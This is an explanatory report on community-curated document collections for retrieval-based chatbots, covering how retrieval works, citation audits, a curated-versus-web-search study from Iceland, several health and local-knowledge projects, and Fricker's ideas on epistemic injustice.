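# Community-curated knowledge sources for AI chatbots: who vets what they retrieve, and how the affected community could govern it

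## How a chatbot gets its sources and who chooses them

A community-curated knowledge source is a collection of documents that a chatbot uses to answer questions, and that the people affected by the answers help to write, check or control. For example, patients might maintain a collection for a chatbot about their illness, or tenants might maintain one for a housing advice chatbot. Many current chatbots look up documents before they answer, so whoever picks the documents has a large influence on what users read.

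People who favour such collections tend to combine three claims: that an approved set of documents serves users better than web search results, that the set improves when the affected community chooses the documents, and that the community should also control the rules. The affected community means the people whose lives the answers describe or influence, whether or not they use the chatbot. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a hospital can run an excellent approved collection without involving any patients.

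### What a model absorbed and what it looks up

A language model is the program that produces a chatbot's text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts that writing well. The parameters hold statistical patterns from the documents rather than the documents themselves. These patterns come only from writing before a cutoff date, and nobody has an easy way to remove the influence of one outdated leaflet.

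Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents for the question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Someone can read, correct or delete those documents, and the next answer changes without retraining. Community curation acts on these documents.

How much retrieval matters depends on the question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. The chatbots' accuracy was 89–97% with web search on and 51–61% with it off. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. With search on, 71.5% of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. News is an extreme case, but retrieval probably also matters for other facts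 that change, such as a local clinic's opening hours.

A chatbot that retrieves documents still draws on what it learned in training. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) examined 90 days of chatbot answers to commercial questions and found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user hadn't named were not supported by any cited page. Even if a community approves every document in a collection, the chatbot's answers can include statements that came from elsewhere.

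### One question, step by step

Suppose a new parent asks a chatbot, "I had a baby three weeks ago and feeding is going badly. Who near me can help?" *Postpartum Sense-Making and AI in a Fragmented Care System* (Freed and Mishevska, 2026) cites a national survey in which 51% of women aged 18–44 would take an urgent breastfeeding concern to an AI chatbot, social media or a search engine before a doctor or a relative. Suppose also that the county runs its own chatbot on a curated collection, meaning a limited set of documents that someone has approved for the chatbot to retrieve from. The collection holds a hospital handbook, a directory of lactation consultants, and a parents' group's list of helpers.

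Before anyone asks the chatbot a question, software cuts each document into passages, typically a few hundred words long, because a whole handbook covers too many subjects to match against one question. A separate, smaller program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

When the parent's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software then compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

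$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $p$ is the passage's. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the question and passage have little to do with each other. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage about the county's lactation clinic at (0.6, 0.8), 0.80 against a national page on low mood after birth at (1, 0), and 0 against the hospital's parking instructions at (−0.6, 0.8). The software passes the few nearest passages to the language model. The score measures only resemblance in meaning, so a page for a clinic that closed last year can score as high as a page for one that is open.

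The model now has the question, the chosen passages and the operator's instructions, such as to use only these passages and name them. It writes a reply with the clinic's phone number and a link to the parents' list. The operator can set the system to decline to answer when no passage closely matches the question. In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) showed focus groups a mock-up of such a tool for pregnancy and the period after birth. The mock-up either matched a question to clinician-verified documents or declined to answer.

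Open web search follows the same basic steps, but the process is more complex. It can retrieve any page a search tool can reach, without anyone approving the page first. Chen and Koudas replayed 651 questions about US home internet through the developer interface of a small ChatGPT model. The model rewrote each question into about four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. Every page it cited had first come up in its own search. The exact numbers may differ for a parent's question in the consumer app, but the order of the steps should be the same.

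### Where somebody makes a choice

The first choice is which sources can enter at all. An institution or a professional usually decides this for a curated collection. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) describes ClimateQ&A, a chatbot whose developers chose reports by two intergovernmental science panels, about 14,000 pages in all, as its sources. On the open web, a chatbot can retrieve only what its search provider has indexed, and publishers can block access. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against firms that ignore the restrictions. In the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, although every question came from a BBC article. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to crawling and licensing, and a user can't judge the quality of the journalism from either.

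The AI company and its search provider then decide how to rank the pages. Ranking strongly affects which pages are cited, and the ChatGPT model that Chen and Koudas tested cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Outsiders can't easily check the order, since 97% of the retrieved pages were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. The order also changes, and two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages, so a parent who asks in the morning and again at night might hear about different services.

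The model then selects which of the retrieved text to use in its answer, within the training and instructions that the AI company gave it. At equal rank, the odds of being cited were less than a third as high for Reddit threads as for other pages. Even a cited page may contribute little to the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited and found that the summaries drew heavily on Wikipedia and under-used social media and forums, by up to 22 percentage points. The paper's ChatGPT figures come from GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

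Finally, the company that designs the interface decides what the user sees. It can name a source next to each sentence or put all the links behind a button. Freed and Mishevska worry that a chatbot can combine clinical guidance, other mothers' experience and commercial content in one reply, hiding differences in their origin and authority. Links do little to fix this because few people follow them. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. The company can also withhold an answer. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google for advice on baby care and pregnancy and found 157 AI summaries that were in the page's code but never appeared on screen. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google may well have been right to hide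 them, but parents had no part in the decision.

### Contributing, vetting and governing

By default, the affected community has none of these roles except writing some of the text. It can take part at three levels.

- Contributing means supplying material: posts, documents, stories, corrections. The contributor has no say in whether anyone uses it.
- Vetting means judging whether a document or source may be used, and recording that judgment.
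- Governing means holding binding power over the rules, the vetting and the appeals. Binding is the important word, because an advisory board that the operator can ignore doesn't govern.

The parents' group contributes to the county's chatbot when it hands over its list of helpers. If a hospital librarian then decides which names stay, the parents have only contributed. If the hospital instead sets up a panel of parents to approve each entry, the parents also vet the list, but the hospital still writes the criteria and could remove every independent midwife at any time. The parents govern the list once they can change the criteria, reverse decisions and hear complaints, and the hospital has to comply.

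The levels don't have to come in that order. A parents' board could have full power over the rules for a collection that midwives write and check. Most often, though, the community only contributes. Anyone who answers a breastfeeding question on Reddit may be supplying a chatbot with material, usually without knowing it.

Existing health tools tend to put professionals in charge of vetting and leave governing vague. Balloli and colleagues point to Rosie and Jacaranda, two systems that retrieve vetted documents to answer questions about maternal health, and note that such tools rarely specify who defines "vetted" or what happens after an error. When shown a mock-up, their 24 participants (pregnant women and recent mothers, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas) asked who had validated the content, when, and what would happen if it was wrong. One clinician asked who would keep it up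 to date. Asking people such questions in a focus group is consultation, which ranks below all three levels unless their answers end up in the collection or in the rules.

### What chatbots cite now

Volunteers already do a good deal of vetting for commercial chatbots. It is hard to say how much, because every published figure depends on the questions used to produce it.

In an audit from May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English-language questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with about 3.6% of citations, and Reddit had about 1.6%. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of citations, and the rest were spread across a very large number of other sites, most of which were cited only once or twice. 8.8% of the answers cited no sources.

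Other question sets produce very different results. Huang and colleagues used 11,000 real Google searches on topics ranging from music to religion. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and fact-checking sites unsurprisingly supplied 16–35% of the citations. *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs*, from the web-analytics vendor Similarweb, draws on prompts the company monitors in the United States.

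| Audit | Questions | What it counts | Wikipedia | Reddit or social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on politics, health, environment | Share of citations | 3.6% | Reddit 1.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 Google searches | Share of questions where the site is cited | 49% (GPT-4o-mini with search), 28% (Google's AI summaries) | Reddit 7% (Google's AI summaries) |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 on baby care and pregnancy | Share of sources in Google's AI summaries | About 1% | – |
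| Vykopal and colleagues | 100 fact-checked claims | Share of citations | – | Social media 1–5% |
| Chen and Koudas | 651 on US home internet | Share of Gemini's citations | – | Reddit 13% |
| Similarweb | Vendor's own prompts | Share of ChatGPT's citations | 13.2% | Reddit 12.0% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. The 49% is a share of questions and the 3.6% is a share of citations, so an answer with ten links, one of them to Wikipedia, counts as a full hit in the first and as a tenth in the second. The two figures therefore conflict less than they seem to. Much of the remaining difference comes from the subject of the question. For the parent in the example, the relevant figure is the 1% for baby care and pregnancy, where health sites dominate, so a headline that chatbots get their information from Wikipedia would mislead her.

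Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages they could read through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% as machine-written. They treat this as a minimum because the detector missed nearly a third of the articles in a trial on sites known for machine-written text. It flagged 1.3% of the cited Wikipedia pages and 12% of the cited Reddit threads. One would expect this difference if Wikipedia's editors are checking pages effectively, but it doesn't prove that they caused it.

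Wikipedia's editors argue over wording, remove bad edits and rate outside sources for reliability. Reddit's users vote on posts, and volunteer moderators delete some. Both groups vet content for their own site and its readers. Chatbots then use that content, sometimes to answer people far outside the group that vetted it. For example, Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

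Reddit's volunteer moderators have no say in how chatbots use the content they moderate. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations averaged 3.83% from mid-July to early August 2026 and had dropped to 0.52% by mid-August, according to figures from the tracking firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch doesn't know the cause and can't rule out a fault in its own data. If OpenAI did change how it selects sources, Reddit's moderators didn't get to vote on the change.

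Wikimedia organisations have begun to object to how chatbots use Wikipedia. The encyclopedia has relied on a cycle in which volunteers write articles, search engines send readers, and a few readers become editors or donors. A July 2026 study by the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, argues that chatbots are breaking this cycle. According to the summary in ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), the study holds that control over how knowledge is produced and validated is at stake, as well as traffic. In the autumn the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, submitted a brief in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the brief's position would let developers keep training models on copied pages but require chatbots to comply with a page's licence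 when they fetch it to answer a question. As of 2 November the judge had not accepted the brief. Even if the court adopted its position in full, editors would gain credit for their text but no vote on how chatbots rank, rewrite or display it.

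## Whether to build a curated collection or search the open web

Anyone who sets up a chatbot for a community first has to decide whether it will answer from approved documents or from whatever a search tool finds. An approved collection's coverage, the share of users' questions it has enough material to answer, is never complete. Open web search can find something on almost any question, but nobody has checked the pages. Some of what community members know isn't on the web, which gives communities another reason to build a collection.

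### An Icelandic comparison

The most direct evidence comes from Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The state funds it, but its editors work independently. In 2026 they were preparing to relaunch it with AI-written answers before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested both methods before the public could use either.

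The researchers used an AI model to turn material from a fact-checking project on the referendum into 287 questions. They covered topics such as Norway's relationship with the EU, the positions in the Icelandic debate and common misconceptions. A Google Gemini model then answered each question twice. In collection mode, it received the closest matches from about 670 articles that experts had written for the site between 2011 and 2013. In web mode, it ran its own searches, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages.

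Five paid reviewers produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. For each answer, they filled in seven yes/no items, such as whether it addressed the question and whether it was accurate. They could also flag a cited web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag a cited collection article only as outdated, because the site's editors had already approved it.

| Measure | Collection | Web search |
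|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits, all evaluations | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable, only where the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Relevant sources, only where the answer addressed the question | 78% | 65% |
| Accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
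| Accurate, only where the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% (no significant difference) |

The 35% and the 6% aren't directly comparable because reviewers had no way to flag a collection article as biased, so we can't tell from the study how much more trustworthy the collection was. The web figure is still useful on its own. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers mostly objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and news reports that the model had cited in place of the original document. They flagged only about one cited page in ten, but web answers cited nearly six pages on average, so a third of them cited at least one flagged page.

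Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question and read in Icelandic about as well as the others, so a reader probably couldn't spot them from the writing. The reviewers were much less willing to publish them, however (47% against 81%), so an editor who looks at the whole answer would catch some of the problem.

### Why the collection did worse overall and better when it answered

The collection's low scores come mainly from the model's refusals. When the articles didn't contain enough to answer a question, the model usually replied that the site's material was insufficient. Of the collection answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement like this. Reviewers often marked refusals down on other items too, so they lowered the collection's averages on all items.

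Excluding refusals, the collection did better than web search on publishability, relevance of sources and quality of language, and about the same on accuracy. Web search's advantage was that it answered many more questions. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers judged both versions, web search answered 82 that the collection didn't, and the collection answered 8 that web search didn't.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for this reversal. The collection answered only about half of its questions, and those may have been the easier ones. Questions about settled matters, such as how the EU's institutions work, are likely to be both well covered in old articles and simple to answer. A fairer test would compare the two methods only on questions both answered, but the paper doesn't report one.

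Einarsson and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between coverage and trust, and it held for all six types of question in the study. Depending on the type, the collection left 31% to 59% of questions unanswered, and 25% to 58% of web answers had a flagged source. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the trade-off by sending, say, all the historical questions to the collection and everything else to the web.

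### Why a list of trusted sites didn't solve the problem

One compromise is to search the web but tell the model which sites to trust. The Icelandic web mode already had such a list, with EU institutions, government offices, statistical agencies and some news outlets on it. The researchers ran all 287 questions twice more, once with the list in the instructions and once without. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it, so most citations went to other sites even when the model had the list.

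These figures measure how closely the model kept to the list, not the quality of its sources, since a site that isn't on the list may still be good. They also apply only to a list written into the model's instructions. An operator could instead configure the search tool to return only listed sites, but the study didn't test that. This limit would turn the list into something close to a curated collection, with the same gaps, and would give whoever maintains it a lot of editorial power. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of it for that reason, especially when the maintainer is a public body.

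The web answers in the main study never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the follow-up test, the same model cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. The two were run a few days apart and collected citations in different formats, which was apparently enough to change which outlets appeared. An operator who checks the sources once before launch can't assume that they will stay the same.

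### How far the Icelandic result reaches

The reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs, and other people might have flagged different pages. They may have leaned towards the EU, and the outlet they flagged most often is a broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance, but they also flagged an article from the European Movement, a pro-EU group, for not being neutral. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from the collection or the web. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers both flagged a source on only six of those, so most flags are one person's opinion.

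The collection was also unusually old. It dated from Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU, so it couldn't have covered the 2026 debate. An up-to-date collection would have answered more than 48.5% of the questions, though nobody knows how many more.

For a community project, the study's most important limit is that 87 expert contributors wrote the articles and university editors approved them. The study provides mixed evidence on the first of the three claims, that an approved set of documents serves users better than web search. It provides no evidence on whether a set chosen by the affected community would do better than one chosen by experts.

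### A worked example with 1,000 questions

An operator can combine the two methods by having the chatbot try the collection first and search the web when the collection falls short. The Icelandic figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would help.

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions like those in the study. With web search alone, about 350 answers would contain a source that a reviewer would flag. If the chatbot searched the collection first, it would answer about 485 questions from the collection and use the web for the other 515. At the same 35% rate, about 180 of those web answers would contain a flagged source, roughly half as many as with web search alone.

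| Set-up | Questions answered | Answers with a flagged web source | Answers with an outdated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 915 | 350 | Not assessed |
| Collection only | 485 | 0 | 60 |
| Collection first, with a perfect switch to the web | 955 | 180 | 30 |
| Collection first, switching whenever the reply contains a disclaimer | 875 | 245 | 20 |

The estimate of 180 assumes that web search does as well on the leftover questions as on the whole set. Search could easily do worse on them, since the collection tends to fail on recent and disputed matters, where good pages are scarcer. If the rate of flagged answers rose to 45%, the estimate would be about 230.

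It also assumes that the software can detect when the collection has failed. The simplest trigger would be a disclaimer in the answer that the model lacks material, but that disclaimer appeared in 70% of all collection answers, including many that reviewers accepted as addressing the question. A chatbot that searched the web whenever the disclaimer appeared would do so for about 700 questions, and about 245 answers would have a flagged source. About 65 other questions would get a reply that didn't address them, and the chatbot wouldn't search the web because the reply contained no disclaimer. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the trigger, and an operator would need to test it separately.

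Whether to have a web fallback at all depends on how bad a doubtful source is compared with no answer. Let a missing answer cost 1 and an answer with a flagged source cost $h$, and count outdated articles as flagged too. For 1,000 questions, the collection alone costs $60h + 515$, and the collection with a perfect switch to the web costs $210h + 45$. The two are equal when

$$h = \frac{515-45}{210-60} \approx 3.1$$

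On these figures, refusing to answer is better only if an answer with a doubtful source is more than about three times as bad as no answer. Many people would set $h$ well above 3 for a question about medicine doses in pregnancy, but they might not for a question about a party's position on fisheries. The calculation also leaves out what people do after a refusal. If they go straight to a general chatbot that searches the web, the refusal protects the institution's reputation more than it protects them.

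### Finding the gaps before launch

Coverage varies widely by subject, so the Icelandic 48.5% is a poor guide to what another collection would achieve. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical chatbot for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's own device. To audit its collection's coverage, the researchers ran a set of queries from Kenya through seven retrieval methods, pooled the top 20 passages from each, and checked whether any were relevant. They found relevant passages for 96.5% of the queries by a lenient standard and 89.4% by a strict one. These figures aren't directly comparable with Iceland's, because holding a relevant passage is an easier test than producing an answer that satisfies a reviewer. Still, midwifery has standard reference works and a fairly stable set of problems, which a referendum campaign lacks.

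A chatbot can give a poor answer even when its collection contains the right text. *MAM-AI* describes an example in which the software retrieved a source's definition section and a study exercise instead of the instructions for managing the condition, and the answer was vague. An operator who sees a weak answer should check whether the collection lacks the material or the search missed it, because adding documents helps only in the first case.

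A simple way to find gaps in a curated collection is to test it with real questions. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, which answers from a collection that doctors curated. Before launch, the partner organisation gathered 197 questions that health workers often ask. The chatbot couldn't answer 76 of them, mostly because the collection had nothing on the subject, so the team added documents on those subjects and repeated the process. Around 200 questions is enough for a rough estimate of the share a chatbot can answer. If the questions are a fair sample and it answers half of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

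In the pilot that followed, test users asked 374 questions and received "I don't know" 75 times. Most of these failures came from speech recognition and translation. For example, the software translated ASHA, the English acronym for the health workers, as "hope", which is what "asha" means in Hindi. A project that serves people in a less widely used language should expect some apparent gaps in its collection to be speech recognition or translation errors.

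When the collection in *ASHABot* has no answer, the system sends the question to several nurse-midwives instead of searching the web. A language model combines their replies into one answer, following the majority where they disagree, and asks more nurse-midwives if there are fewer than three relevant replies or a tie. Doctors on the research team can then approve the new material for the collection, so the next person with the same question gets an immediate answer. Relying on nurse-midwives keeps out unchecked web pages, but they have little time to spare. One or two of them serve four or five villages in the area, so the designers have the chatbot forward only the questions it can't answer.

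### Local knowledge that search handles badly

The Icelandic test compared two kinds of published text, but a lot of local knowledge is unwritten or in places that search engines cover badly.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 language models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census and other public data, local news and local Reddit threads. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest on non-numerical questions, at 56.8%, compared with 52.5% without it. (The abstract reports a gain of 13.6 points, which matches the gap to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.) GPT-4.1 fell from 47.0% to 35.6% with search. The researchers point out that search engines only partly index county newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports, and that an answer often has to be pieced together from several of them.

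These are 2025 models, and current ones probably search better. But even a better search can only find what somebody has put online. For the parent who needs help with feeding, a directory might list four lactation consultants. Other parents may know that one has stopped taking new clients and another will visit at weekends if you ask.

### Getting unwritten knowledge into a collection

People rarely offer such knowledge when asked to "contribute data". *Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) presents a method for drawing it out, based on three workshops with 24 Atlanta residents. Participants were often reluctant to share stories at first, and much of the method responds to that reluctance.

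The facilitators told the residents that they were the neighbourhood experts and kept their own role small. They projected a large satellite image of the area onto a table covered with paper, and the residents began by tracing the map and marking places that mattered to them. This gave everyone something easy to do and tied later stories to exact locations. The facilitators could also project maps of income and population when relevant to the conversation.

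How facilitators asked questions also mattered. They asked first about what people liked, such as their favourite spots, and later about the area's problems. They asked about particular events instead of general opinions. "How's the public transit in the area?" tends to get a short verdict, whereas asking about someone's last visit gets times, places and what it was like. Participants then added to each other's accounts and disputed some of them. A parents' group could do the same by asking members about the last time they needed help with feeding and whom they called first.

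After the workshop, the conversation has to become something that a chatbot can retrieve:

1. The team transcribes the recordings word for word.
2. Software divides the transcript into separate stories, and researchers and community members check the divisions.
3. Each story goes into a record with its full text, a pseudonym for the teller, a time, a location, the factual claims it contains, and links to stories that support or dispute it.
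4. The team takes the records back to the community, whose members confirm that the meaning is right and that they consent to its use. A record's status can be unverified, community-verified, disputed or retracted.

One resident described walking home from a festival for almost an hour in muddy boots, without proper sidewalks. The claim about sidewalks is specific enough for anyone to go and check. Another resident said people believe you can't go downtown after 8pm, but didn't think the area was that bad. If the software stored only "you can't go there after 8pm", a chatbot could repeat as fact a belief the speaker questioned. Keeping the full story with the extracted claim reduces this risk, as long as the chatbot retrieves both.

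### Whether the stories improve the answers

The researchers give two pieces of evidence that such stories are needed. They first sorted 1,000 wrong answers from the county benchmark by type of error. Missing facts made up 31.8%, misunderstandings of local culture 23.4%, confusion about places 12.4%, and information from the wrong time 9.1%. These total 76.7%, and the researchers argue that local stories could address most of them. That seems plausible for the cultural errors but less convincing for the missing facts, because the benchmark includes many questions about census figures, which a census table would answer better than a workshop would.

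They then asked GPT-5, a leading model at the time, 20 factual questions from the workshops without giving it any extra material. Four answers were fully correct, twelve were partly right or vague, and three were wrong, with errors such as naming the wrong local official or mixing up nearby places. The paper doesn't account for the remaining question, which may be why it reports the success rate as "fewer than 21%" instead of 20%. The residents' stories contained the missing facts in most of the cases where GPT-5 fell short.

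The researchers didn't test whether adding the stories would fix the answers. They also don't report testing the model with web search on these questions, so some of the facts may have been online all along. The questions came from the same workshops as the stories, so they were bound to suit the stories better than a random resident's questions would. A fair trial would take questions from residents who hadn't attended the workshops and compare answers from the model alone, with web search, and with the stories.

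The method poses risks to the people who take part. The more specific a story is, the more useful it is to a chatbot and the easier it is to work out who told it. Someone may also be happy to tell a story to eight neighbours but regret it when a chatbot repeats it to strangers. Community validators in the Atlanta project could withdraw or redact material at any time, which seems like the minimum for a collection built this way.

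### Letting members write and share their own documents

Workshops produce rich material, but they are slow. *Knoll* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) presents a lighter approach, in which people write or clip text themselves and share it. Knoll is a browser extension that works with ChatGPT and Claude. People share text as knowledge modules, each of which can be a Google document, a text file on the code-hosting site GitHub, or passages clipped from web pages. For example, a student might write a module of advice on choosing a supervisor, which other students could add to their own chatbot from a public gallery or through a link.

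When the user sends a question, Knoll compares it with the modules the user has switched on and selects the five closest. A second model scores each of them for relevance from 0 to 1, and Knoll drops those below 0.3. It adds the remaining text to the question before the chatbot receives it, and shows the user which modules it used.

Over two months, 203 people installed Knoll and 135 of them sent at least one question through it. They sent 14,378 questions, of which 1,690 drew on a module. The researchers had annotators compare GPT-4o's answers with and without the modules for 100 of these questions. Where a question needed outside knowledge, the annotators preferred the answer with modules in 81.5% of comparisons. Where the modules were irrelevant, they preferred it in 54.8%, which is close to chance.

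The 81.5% comes from a comparison with a model that had no added documents, so it shows that relevant local text is better than none, but not that the modules would beat web search. One of the five annotators was also an author of the paper, but survey respondents who judged answers to their own questions also arrived at 81.5%.

Knoll's designers preferred to include too much rather than miss something useful, and the top-ranked module was relevant to the question only 49% of the time. An irrelevant module often did no harm, but sometimes the model followed it instead of the question. One user asked for papers on managing personal information and got only papers from a single 2025 conference, because a module listed them. Another asked for summer research internships and got tips on how to apply. A third asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar in an essay, but Knoll added the assignment guidelines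 and the model rewrote the content. A community collection could fail in the same way if the chatbot treated it as everything known about a subject.

The trial also suggests that contributions will be scarce. Users created only nine modules, mostly for themselves, and the researchers had written the initial set. But the trial lasted only two months, and most users came through a university campaign that advertised particular modules, so a community with a shared need might well contribute more. Some users also hesitated to rely on other people's modules. One said that when an answer looked wrong, they couldn't tell whether the model had made it up or the module was mistaken. Few people will read a module of 150,000 words to find out, so shared collections need somebody to check them. Knoll also can't help with knowledge that people struggle to put into words, and a workshop is probably better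 for that.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A curated collection is the better choice when the subject is limited and changes slowly, and when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Clinical guidance for midwives fits this description. So does a contested subject in a small language, if someone keeps the collection current, because much of what a search tool finds there may be opinion or campaign material. Without money or volunteers for regular updates, a collection will gradually become like the Icelandic one, which is reliable on old questions but doesn't cover new ones.

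Open web search makes more sense when questions are broad or about recent events and good publishers already cover them. It also suits a group that can't maintain a collection, as long as users can see the sources and a mistake would do little harm. The operator should still have people regularly check a sample of the cited pages, because an answer can read well even when its sources are poor, and the mix of sources can change without warning.

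A small collection combined with web search makes sense for many community projects. Members can concentrate on information that is missing or wrong on the web, such as which clinic answers its phone, instead of rewriting what a health service or city council already publishes well. The chatbot can then search the collection first. The Icelandic reviewers noticed that the web mode sometimes cited a weaker page when the site's own archive had a better article. The researchers had left the archive off the list of trusted sites to test the rest of the web, and they recommend adding it for the public version. The same approach would work for a parents' group with forty checked entries, if the chatbot labels which parts of an answer came from the group and which from the web.

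## Who should judge what is reliable

A parents' group can label its entries as checked, but readers still need to know who checked them and why that person's judgment should count. Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to remove an entry and the parents who wrote it want to keep it. They are disputing epistemic authority, the standing to have others accept one's judgment about what is true or reliable. Both sides have a strong case, though mostly for different kinds of statement.

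### The case for professionals

Clinicians can draw on evidence that no group of patients could gather from experience. Suppose a medicine seriously harms one breastfed baby in 1,000. A group of 200 parents who used it has an 82% chance of seeing no such case ($0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$), so its members could honestly report that the medicine is harmless. A researcher with records of 100,000 babies whose mothers took the medicine would expect about 100 cases. Clinicians are also trained to compare these babies with babies whose mothers didn't take it, because some babies fall ill for other reasons.

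Clinicians in focus groups run by Balloli and colleagues saw patients as experts in their own pregnancies who tend to assume that other pregnancies will go the same way. They said that correcting such beliefs takes one-to-one conversation, and that their patient load leaves little time for it.

Professionals are also more accountable for their mistakes than volunteers. A doctor who approves dangerous advice can be sued or lose their licence, while a volunteer can usually leave the group without penalty. Popular errors harm people who had no say in them, such as a baby whose parents refuse a vaccine because of a rumour. If most of a group believes the rumour, community vetting could add it to the collection, and the chatbot would repeat it as community-approved information.

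### The case for the affected community

Users often want more than a fact. Participants in every focus group said that pregnant women and new mothers also look for reassurance and for people who have been through the same thing. When a parent writes that feeding is going badly, she might be asking about pain, the baby's weight, or whether it's all right to stop. Another parent is probably more likely to see all three questions and to notice if the collection answers only one.

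Members may also discover an institution's error before the institution admits it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured water that smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found high levels of lead. A chatbot that answered only from the city's documents would presumably have repeated the officials' dismissals.

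Official advice can also be correct but hard to use. One mother in the focus groups wanted to check which migraine medicines her clinicians had said she could take while pregnant. The answer was in her after-visit summaries, but some were 14 pages long, so she found it faster to search Google. A clinician checking those summaries for accuracy might have found nothing to correct.

Flint also shows the limits of what residents could establish alone. They could tell from the water's colour and smell that something was wrong, but finding the lead took laboratory tests. This suggests a third position, in which the authority to judge depends on the type of claim.

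### Unfair disbelief and missing words

The philosopher Miranda Fricker offers a reason to listen to communities besides getting better information. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong done to a speaker when a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give them too little credibility. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is charged with raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, prejudice has distorted the jurors' perception of Robinson so much that they sincerely don't believe him.

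Fricker counts a mistaken judgment as testimonial injustice only when it stems from prejudice. A pharmacist who rejects a mother's entry because he assumes that people with her accent are ignorant does her an injustice, but he makes an innocent error if he rejects it because he has confused her with someone else. The entry is lost in both cases, so a project can tell them apart only if reviewers record their reasons and somebody compares rejections across groups.

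Fricker thinks a hearer should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, rather than treat credibility as a scarce good to be shared out equally. Her theory therefore supports neither an equal say for patients and pharmacists on side effects nor unlimited trust in professionals. She describes an overburdened family doctor whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. They give him more credibility than his knowledge warrants, and his best advice might mislead them. Approval, unlike credibility, is limited to one decision per entry, so the project has to decide who signs off even when the pharmacist and the parent both deserve belief.

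*Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006) describes a second wrong, hermeneutical injustice, which arises when unequal power leaves a group short of the words, concepts and stories people use to make sense of their own experience. One of Fricker's examples is Wendy Sanford, who joined a women's discussion group in the late 1960s. Sanford and her husband had both blamed her for what people now call postnatal depression. After 45 minutes of hearing other women's stories, she realised that it wasn't a personal failing. Before that meeting, she had no way to describe what was wrong, so the injustice didn't depend on anyone disbelieving her.

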